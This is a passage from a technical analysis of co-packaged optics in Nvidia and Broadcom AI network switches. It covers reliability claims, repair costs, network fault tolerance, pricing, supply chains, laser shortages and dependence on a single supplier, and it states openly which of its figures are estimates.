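| If the true MTBF per 400 Gb/s port is | Expected failures in one month |
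|---|---|
| 550,000 hours, Meta's figure for pluggable modules | 83 |
| 2.6 million hours, Meta's figure for Bailly | 17 |
| 8.25 million hours, 15 times the pluggable figure | 5 or 6 |

The expected failure counts are so far apart that one month of actual counts would show which is closest. Rojas reports that Nvidia credits the deployment with a longer mean time between interruptions, but does not give the time in hours.

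### The basis for Nvidia's 5x, 10x and 15x

Nvidia has explained its reliability claims only briefly. It attributes the tenfold gain in resiliency to "reducing the number of overall optical components that may fail". This suggests that Nvidia calculated the figure from the parts list, though it could also have unreleased test results.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Debuts as the World First 200G Co-Packaged Optics* lists a quarter as many lasers and 13 times better laser reliability. If the 13x applies to each laser, total laser failures fall by a factor of 52. If it already accounts for the smaller number of lasers, total failures fall by a factor of 13, and each laser is only about three times as reliable as before.

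Better lasers alone can't produce a tenfold gain. Kohli and Teissier assume that a different type of laser causes about 40% of the failures in a link. If the same share held for the lasers in pluggable transceivers, lasers that never failed would reduce failures by a factor of only 1.7. The rest would have to come from removing DSPs, connectors and other parts and replacing them with very reliable engines.

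Nvidia's claim of fivefold "link flap-free" uptime is close to Meta's result, but Meta's test doesn't confirm it. Meta compared only the optics, while part of Nvidia's gain over off-the-shelf Ethernet could come from how its network cards and switches handle a flap.

*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that cut one link between a server and its leaf switch. The connection crashed when the network had a single plane, but with four planes the network card moved the traffic to the other three in less than 3 milliseconds. A customer replacing ordinary single-plane Ethernet with this system would see far fewer interruptions even if the optics were the same.

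The Ethernet photonics switches entered full production only in August 2026, so they have had little time in the field. None of the customers Nvidia has named appears to have published failure rates for them. For now, the 5x, 10x and 15x figures are Nvidia's claims, and Meta's Bailly test offers indirect support for a gain of about two to five times.

### Repairing a co-packaged switch

Replacing a pluggable transceiver takes seconds, as ServeTheHome points out, but finding the faulty one can take much longer. Nvidia says troubleshooting and repair can take hours of manual work. With co-packaged switches, technicians still have to find out whether the fault is in a laser, a fiber, an engine or the module at the other end of the link.

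A repair disturbs more or less equipment depending on which part failed. The table counts 800 Gb/s ports and assumes a laser's four lanes belong to the same port.

| Failed part | Ports it takes out | Repair | Ports the repair interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 Tb/s pluggable module | up to 2 | replace the module | 2 |
| One laser, Nvidia SN6810-LD | 1 | replace the laser module | 8 |
| One optical engine, Nvidia SN6810-LD | up to 4 | replace the switch | 128 |
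| One optical engine, Nvidia SN6800-LD | up to 4 | replace the switch | 512 |
| One optical engine, Broadcom Bailly | up to 8 | replace the switch | 64 |

Lasers fail more often than any other part, so making them replaceable avoids the worst outcome in many cases. But each laser module holds eight lasers, so replacing a module to fix one laser briefly disconnects seven healthy ports along with the faulty one.

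A failed engine is a bigger problem in the Ethernet switches, because Nvidia solders the engines in place and the spares are of little use once the fibers are attached. The sockets in the Quantum-X switch should make repair easier in principle, but each socket adds a connection that can fail. Yi and Wilkerson make this point about detachable designs in general, and argue that manufacturers still have to prove such designs reliable at scale.

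The fibers inside the chassis are another possible source of faults. An SN6810-LD needs 1,024 fibers for data, one in each direction for each of its 512 lanes, plus others to bring in the laser light. With pluggable optics, all the fiber is outside the switch, where a technician can clean or replace it. Broadcom tested its fiber connector for resistance to dust, but that result doesn't apply to Nvidia's.

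When an engine fails, an operator can leave the affected ports dead, keep using the others and put off replacing the switch until planned maintenance. This works best between leaf and spine switches, where traffic can take many other routes. On the server side of a leaf switch, each dead port cuts off some or all of a GPU's connection.

### The cost of an unserviceable failure

Meta's results include a 0.06% rate of unserviceable failures, which technicians can't repair on site. Patel and colleagues note that each one disables an entire Bailly switch, with its 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. But Alduino said that Meta had seen no unserviceable failures in 15 million device-hours.

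The 0.06% may come from one failure in 15 million port-hours, which is equivalent to 0.058% of ports a year (8,760 ÷ 15,000,000). That could be one actual failure, or a cautious allowance for one that hadn't happened. The figure could also mean 0.06% of switches a year, which would be far less serious.

In a year, a fleet of 1,000 Bailly-sized switches would accumulate 1.12 billion port-hours at 400 Gb/s. Pluggable optics would fail about 2,040 times, if the 550,000-hour figure applies to each port, and co-packaged optics about 430 times. Suppose every ordinary failure takes out one 800 Gb/s port for four hours, and every unserviceable one takes out all 64 of a switch's ports until a replacement switch is running.

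| Optics and assumption | Unserviceable failures a year | Time to replace a switch | 800 Gb/s port-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable | 0 | – | 8,200 |
| Co-packaged, none unserviceable | 0 | – | 1,700 |
| Co-packaged, 0.06% of switches a year | 0.6 | 24 hours | 2,600 |
| Co-packaged, 0.06% of ports a year | 75 | 1 hour | 6,200 |
| Co-packaged, 0.06% of ports a year | 75 | 24 hours | 116,600 |

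In the last row, co-packaged optics fail almost five times less often than pluggable optics but lose 14 times as many port-hours. The 75 unserviceable failures cause nearly all of the loss, 115,200 port-hours (75 failures × 64 ports × 24 hours). At that failure rate, the operator would have to replace a whole switch in less than 84 minutes to lose fewer port-hours than with pluggable optics. If Meta's 550,000 hours refers to a module instead of a port, the limit is about 33 minutes. Replacing a switch that fast requires spares on site and staff who can reconnect the fibers, power and coolant.

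Even in the worst case, the network loses only 0.02% of the fleet's 561 million port-hours. The effect on the GPUs is greater. If the 64-port switch is a leaf in a single-plane network, replacing it disconnects 32 GPUs, and any job using them has to stop or continue without them.

If an operator uses Nvidia's four-chip SN6800-LD as a leaf switch, removing it to replace one optical engine disconnects 256 GPUs completely. Single-chip switches in separate planes avoid this risk.

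### Networks that route around bad links

More reliable links are worth less when the network can keep working after links fail. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. It splits each network card's connection among four or eight parallel planes, and a protocol called MRC spreads the packets of each data transfer over many paths, typically 128 to 256.

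If a packet is lost and the network gives no sign of congestion, MRC treats the packet's path as failed. The network card stops using that path within tens of microseconds and resends the packet on another. It then sends test packets along the old path and returns to it only after enough of them get through. The switches don't have to calculate new routes, because the network card writes the whole route into each packet.

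The results come from production clusters with pluggable optics. In one cluster, links between leaf and spine switches flapped constantly during a very large training job, with almost no effect on its speed. The operators now leave these links in service and give their repair low priority. During a job on 75,000 GPUs, the operators had to reboot spine switches four times. In the case that Araujo and colleagues describe in detail, training slowed briefly when the switch stopped forwarding packets, and the reboot itself had no effect.

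Khashab and colleagues found much the same with Nvidia's own system, which uses a different method of balancing traffic. Flaps between leaf and spine switches had a negligible effect on a training job, while flaps on a server's link slowed it by less than 5%. They also simulated a network of 64,000 nodes with 10 leaf-to-spine flaps a minute, each lasting 10 seconds. They based this rate on the worst periods in real clusters, and still saw no slowdown.

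Links between servers and leaf switches are harder to protect, because there are only a few planes to choose from. In a simulated cluster of 256,000 GPUs, flaps on these links made the slowest data exchanges take 20% longer when the network cards adjusted within 10 milliseconds, and 260% longer when they took 300 milliseconds to adjust.

During an OpenAI training job on 50,000 GPUs, a transceiver on a leaf switch malfunctioned, and all four of its links, each to a different server, flapped in quick succession. Training throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. The job didn't crash, and the operators didn't have to remove any servers.

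A co-packaged leaf switch should make such events rarer, but each one wastes little computing time. If every transceiver facing a server flapped once in 300,000 hours, a cluster of 131,072 GPUs would have about 10 of these events a day. If each one cut throughput by a quarter for one minute, together they would waste less than 0.2% of the cluster's time. Kohli and Teissier suggest that fewer failures and flaps could cut the cost of training by about 50%, which is therefore much too high for a network of this kind. Their figure could be closer to the truth for a job that crashes at every flap and takes a long time to restart.

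MRC can't handle a flapping transceiver in the server, because OpenAI's network cards send all four of their 200 Gb/s links through one 800 Gb/s transceiver. When it flaps, the card loses every plane at once and its connections fail. Araujo and colleagues write that this happens in large training jobs, though rarely.

Co-packaged switches leave the server's transceiver in place. In a two-layer network, they replace three of the four optical ports for each GPU. Two of those three are on links between leaf and spine switches, where a flap hardly matters. The third is at the switch end of the server's link, where the network can usually recover within seconds. Araujo and colleagues suggest that a different optical design might avoid the remaining weakness, but the server end of the link would have to change.

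## What the switches cost, who can make them, and dependence on one supplier

The optics in a co-packaged switch probably cost Nvidia about half of what a customer would pay for the transceivers they replace. But Nvidia adds its profit margin, so the customer may pay as much as before or more. Production depends on a few companies and on lasers that are in short supply.

### The optics in one switch

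Patel and colleagues compared the cost of pluggable and co-packaged optics for Nvidia's Quantum-X InfiniBand switch. The pluggable version needs 72 transceivers of 1.6 Tb/s, which cost $72,000 at $1,000 each from a generic supplier. The optical engines and lasers for the co-packaged version cost Nvidia about $35,000 to $40,000.

The $72,000 price includes the transceiver makers' profit, while the lower figure is a cost that excludes Nvidia's profit. Gross margin is the share of a price that remains after the seller's direct costs, so at a 60% margin the cost is 40% of the price, and the price is 2.5 times the cost. Patel and colleagues estimate that at this margin the buyer would pay $80,000 to $90,000 for the optics, $8,000 to $18,000 more than for transceivers.

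The engine cost, transceiver price and margin are all estimates. The example also uses 36 engines of 3.2 Tb/s, which Patel and colleagues expect in a later Quantum switch. The current Quantum model has 72 smaller engines. The SN6810-LD Ethernet switch already uses the larger engines, so the same prices can apply to it.

| | Quantum-X example | SN6810-LD at the same prices |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers replaced | 72 | 64 |
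| Price of the transceivers | $72,000 | $64,000 |
| Engines, including spares | 36 | 36 |
| Cost of the engines to Nvidia | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Price of the engines at a 60% margin | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Margin at which the buyer pays the same | 50% | 44% |

The Ethernet switch does worse because it replaces fewer transceivers and, by Patel and colleagues' count, contains four spare engines. Its optics would cost the buyer $26,000 more than transceivers. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 1.34 kW the switch saves would recover about $4,700 of that over five years.

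These figures leave out some costs on both sides. Patel and colleagues write that the packaging costs more than the engines. The chip in a pluggable switch also needs a package, but a smaller and simpler one. Linear pluggable modules would also be cheaper than the transceivers in the example because they omit the DSP, which accounts for 20 to 30% of the cost of a transceiver's parts. If module makers passed on a saving of $200 to $300 per module, 64 linear modules would cost $45,000 to $51,000.

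No 2026 selling price for Nvidia's photonics switches appears to be public, so the 60% margin remains an assumption. Nvidia's switch range puts some limit on the price, because a buyer can compare the price of the photonic SN6810-LD with a quote for the pluggable SN6600-LD, which has the same chip, plus the price of 64 modules.

### The cost of a whole cluster

Patel and colleagues find a modest saving for a complete cluster of GB300 racks. With a three-layer InfiniBand network, networking makes up 15% of the cluster's cost, and transceivers make up 60% of the networking cost.

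| Change in cost with co-packaged switches | Three layers | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | −86% | −86% |
| Switches | +81% | not given |
| All networking | −31% | −46% |
| Whole cluster | −3% | up to −7% |

Co-packaged optics look cheaper here than in the single-switch example, apparently because the model uses Nvidia's LinkX transceivers, which cost more than generic ones. The percentages imply that switches make up about a quarter of the original networking cost. If generic transceivers cost half as much as LinkX, the saving would fall from 31% of the networking cost to about 7%, which is less than 1% of the cluster's cost.

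The 86% cut seems to include the transceivers in the servers, which Nvidia's switches don't replace, so the real saving should be smaller. But a 31% cut in 15% of the cost should save 4.7%, not 3%. The 7% figure includes the benefit of removing a layer, which an operator can also do with pluggable switches.

Buyers who already pay Nvidia's prices for transceivers stand to save the most from co-packaged optics, while operators that buy generic modules in bulk may save nothing.

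### From wafer to finished switch

Nvidia named a company for each stage of production in August 2026. StorageReview lists the first five, and 张's *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！* adds the last.

1. TSMC makes the silicon photonics.
2. SPIL, a Taiwanese chip-packaging company, packages and tests the chips.
3. Lumentum, an American optics company, makes the laser chips.
4. TFC Communication, a Chinese maker of optical parts, builds them into laser modules.
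5. Foxconn assembles the switch.
6. Nvidia tests the finished switch before shipping it.

Nvidia's March 2025 list of eleven photonics partners also included Browave, Coherent, Corning, Fabrinet, SENKO and Sumitomo Electric. Some of these six may provide a second source for certain parts, but in August Nvidia named only one company for each stage.

TSMC's role is the hardest to replace. Patel and colleagues explain that a company using TSMC's COUPE process must also buy its photonic chips from TSMC, because TSMC does not package photonic wafers from other manufacturers. Broadcom has also moved to COUPE, so a customer that changes from Nvidia to Broadcom still depends on TSMC.

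### Why yields multiply

A package works only if all its required parts work, so its yield is the product of their yields, as Yi and Wilkerson point out. Testing the optical engines before soldering them limits the loss.

Suppose that 90% of newly made engines work, and that 99% of working engines survive soldering. If the manufacturer soldered them without testing, each engine would have an 89.1% chance of working in the finished package. A package needs all 32 engines to work, so only 2.5% of packages would be good (0.891³²). If the manufacturer tested the engines first and discarded the faulty 10%, only soldering losses would remain, and the yield would rise to 72% (0.99³²).

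Spare engines reduce the remaining loss. The SerDes chiplets sit on four sides of the switch die, and each side could, for example, have nine engines but need only eight.

| Chance that an engine survives soldering | Yield with 32 engines and no spares | Yield with one spare on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 74% |
| 99% | 72% | 98.6% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 99.99% |

The order of assembly may also reduce waste. According to Patel and colleagues, the engines go onto the base of the package before the switch chip. If the manufacturer tests the base at that point, it can discard a bad one before adding the switch chip, which is the most expensive part.

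The percentages in this example are illustrative. The real yield of finished packages would allow a much better estimate of what a switch costs to make.

### Limits on production

TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026) identified three constraints on production in July. Few suppliers can make optical engines with high yields and good control of heat. Silicon photonics factories take a long time to expand. Advanced packaging is scarce because processes such as COUPE need the same resources as AI processors. Nvidia's switches may therefore compete with its own GPUs for packaging capacity at TSMC.

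A month earlier, TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) had concluded that the difficulty was now delivering co-packaged optics reliably in large numbers, rather than building them. It also listed testing and accurate fiber alignment as problems.

Laser supply is another constraint. Manufacturers make the lasers from indium phosphide because silicon emits light very poorly. The main limit is the capacity to grow thin crystal layers on indium phosphide wafers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX*, and the machines that do this are heavily backordered.

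In July, supply was already 30% below what customers needed, according to *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026). By October, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, was saying the company had sold out through 2029 (Holloway, 2026, *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029*).

The laser shortage affects pluggable transceivers too, and co-packaged switches have one advantage because they need only a quarter as many lasers. But those lasers have to be more powerful, so a factory can't simply divert its ordinary ones. The shortage could also raise the price of the switch by more than the extra cost of the lasers, because at a 60% gross margin, each additional $1,000 in parts adds $2,500 to the price.

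Nvidia has invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, which together hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, according to James. The investments should help Nvidia get the lasers it needs. They also mean many of its competitors buy lasers from companies Nvidia has a stake in.

Some cloud companies are also signing long-term contracts with silicon photonics suppliers and buying stakes in them, while Google is developing optical components itself, TrendForce reports. On 2 November, Lumentum announced a second major contract for near-packaged or co-packaged optics, with more than $5 billion in purchase commitments. That is about four times the company's quarterly revenue of $1.26 billion, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026).

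### How many switches in 2026 and 2027

Production estimates vary widely. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Drains Foxconn Entire CPO Rack Supply Ahead of Schedule* repeats a Taiwanese industry rumor that Foxconn first expected to ship more than 10,000 units in 2026, then raised its estimates for 2026 and 2027 fivefold. It is unclear how many switches this means, because the article refers to both "racks" and "units", and a rack can hold many switches.

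One way to check both this rumor and Citi's forecast is to count the lasers. In the table, every unit is assumed to be a single-chip Ethernet switch with 128 lasers.

| Estimate | Switches | Lasers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Citi, 2026 | 5,000 | 0.6 million |
| Foxconn's original estimate, 2026 | 10,000 | 1.3 million |
| Foxconn's original estimate, multiplied by five | 50,000 | 6.4 million |
| Citi, 2027 | 209,000 | 26.8 million |

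Lumentum expects demand for its ultra-high-power laser chips to start rising steeply only in the second half of 2027, with its leading customer's large-scale deployment following in 2028, according to *Lumentum电话会*, 鲍's report on the company's August 2026 earnings call. The lasers must arrive before the switches can be finished, so Citi's figure for 2027 looks high unless other suppliers provide many of the lasers. TrendForce also expects the main increase in switch production in 2027 and 2028.

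Lumentum's timetable may partly reflect Nvidia's plans for optical links between GPUs, which would need far more lasers than the scale-out switches. It still suggests that "full production" in August 2026 meant modest volumes compared with what suppliers are preparing for.

### Many transceiver makers, few switch makers

Standard module formats and electrical specifications let an operator choose its transceivers separately from its switches and servers, which gives the operator bargaining power. A three-layer network of 131,072 GPUs needs 327,680 two-port modules in its switches, which would cost $328 million at $1,000 each. If competition among module makers lowers the price by 10%, the operator saves $33 million.

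With co-packaged optics, the operator has to negotiate the price of the optics as part of the switch. Patel and colleagues write that customers can pressure many transceiver companies much more easily than they can pressure a few switch vendors. The operator still depends on the switch vendor after the purchase, because it has to stock whole switches if it wants spares. At the prices in the earlier example, each spare switch would contain about $90,000 of optics, compared with $1,000 for a spare module.

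Buyers of Broadcom's co-packaged switches have a little more choice. They can compare finished switches from companies such as Micas and Celestica, although the chip and optics always come from Broadcom. Patel and colleagues also report that Japan's NTT is buying bare Tomahawk 6 chips from Broadcom and adding its own optical engines. If that works, buyers could choose the optics separately from the chip, at least if they can do their own packaging.

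### Electrical, optical and mechanical interoperability

Equipment from different makers has to be compatible in several ways. Electrical interoperability means the switch chip and the optics can exchange signals. Optical interoperability means the two ends of a fiber use the same wavelengths, number of lanes per fiber, encoding and range of light levels. Mechanical interoperability means the parts fit together.

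The table compares two of Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switches. The connectors come from Nvidia's *Accelerated Ethernet Switching for AI and the Cloud*.

| | SN6600-LD, pluggable | SN6810-LD, co-packaged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | the buyer can choose among compatible modules | Nvidia fixes the connection inside the package |
| Optical | the buyer chooses by selecting a module | Nvidia fixes the type of light, and the other end has to match |
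| Mechanical | 64 standard OSFP sockets | 128 MMC-12 fiber connectors, with soldered engines |

The SN6810-LD therefore lets buyers choose what to connect to the switch, but not which engines are inside it. At the other end of the link, Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) forecasts that Vera Rubin servers will use linear pluggable modules. A linear module must match the server's network card electrically and the switch optically, so the operator needs to test the combination even if each part follows a standard.

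Software creates less dependence on one supplier. Nvidia's Ethernet switches support SONiC, as do the Broadcom-based switches from Celestica and Micas, so an operator can manage all of them with similar tools.

### Standards work

The OIF published an agreement on a 3.2 Tb/s co-packaged module in March 2023. Nvidia's Ethernet engines have the same bandwidth, but that alone doesn't make them interchangeable with modules built to the agreement. The OIF has also defined an OSFP-like format for external laser modules, but another maker's module would still need to supply the wavelength and power that Nvidia's engines require.

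Yi and Wilkerson argue that standards now have to cover the inside of the package, including the connections between chips, the optical layout, how fibers attach, and limits on heat and mechanical stress. Without such standards, every design needs its own parts and tests, which keeps suppliers out. They also warn that setting standards too early could lock the industry into a poor design. Pluggable optics are further along in standardization, since XPO already has a multi-vendor agreement.

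The OCI specification for links between GPUs is the most ambitious attempt at a common standard, but it does not open today's Spectrum-X switches to other suppliers. According to Counterpoint Research, it covers the physical and electrical layers, while Nvidia's links would still use its proprietary NVLink protocol. Nvidia could buy compatible optical parts from other companies during a shortage. Its customers would benefit indirectly from the larger supply, but they would still need Nvidia's switches to connect Nvidia's GPUs.

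### Nvidia's case for a complete system

Nvidia answers concerns about dependence mostly implicitly. Its January 2026 blog post argues for "holistic codesign" of chips, systems, software and AI models. It presents the solderable engine, the detachable fiber connector and automated assembly as parts of one manufacturing process. A change to one could require changes to the others, which is hard for competing companies to coordinate.

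Patel and colleagues argue that a leading company has to go first, because suppliers hesitate to build factories and test equipment without orders, and customers hesitate to order an unproven product. Nvidia can place large orders, invest in suppliers and use the switches with its own GPUs. Broadcom's first two generations of co-packaged switches shipped in very low volumes.

This is a good reason for the first generation to come from one vendor, but a weaker one for later generations. Once suppliers can make engines and laser modules reliably, Nvidia could publish the interfaces and let other companies offer compatible parts. The laser modules would be the easiest to start with, because technicians can already replace them from the front panel.

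Until then, operators can protect themselves by buying from more than one supplier, as Meta does with the chips for its IceCube switch. With co-packaged optics, a similar policy would require separate spare switches and repair procedures for each supplier, so it suits the largest operators best.
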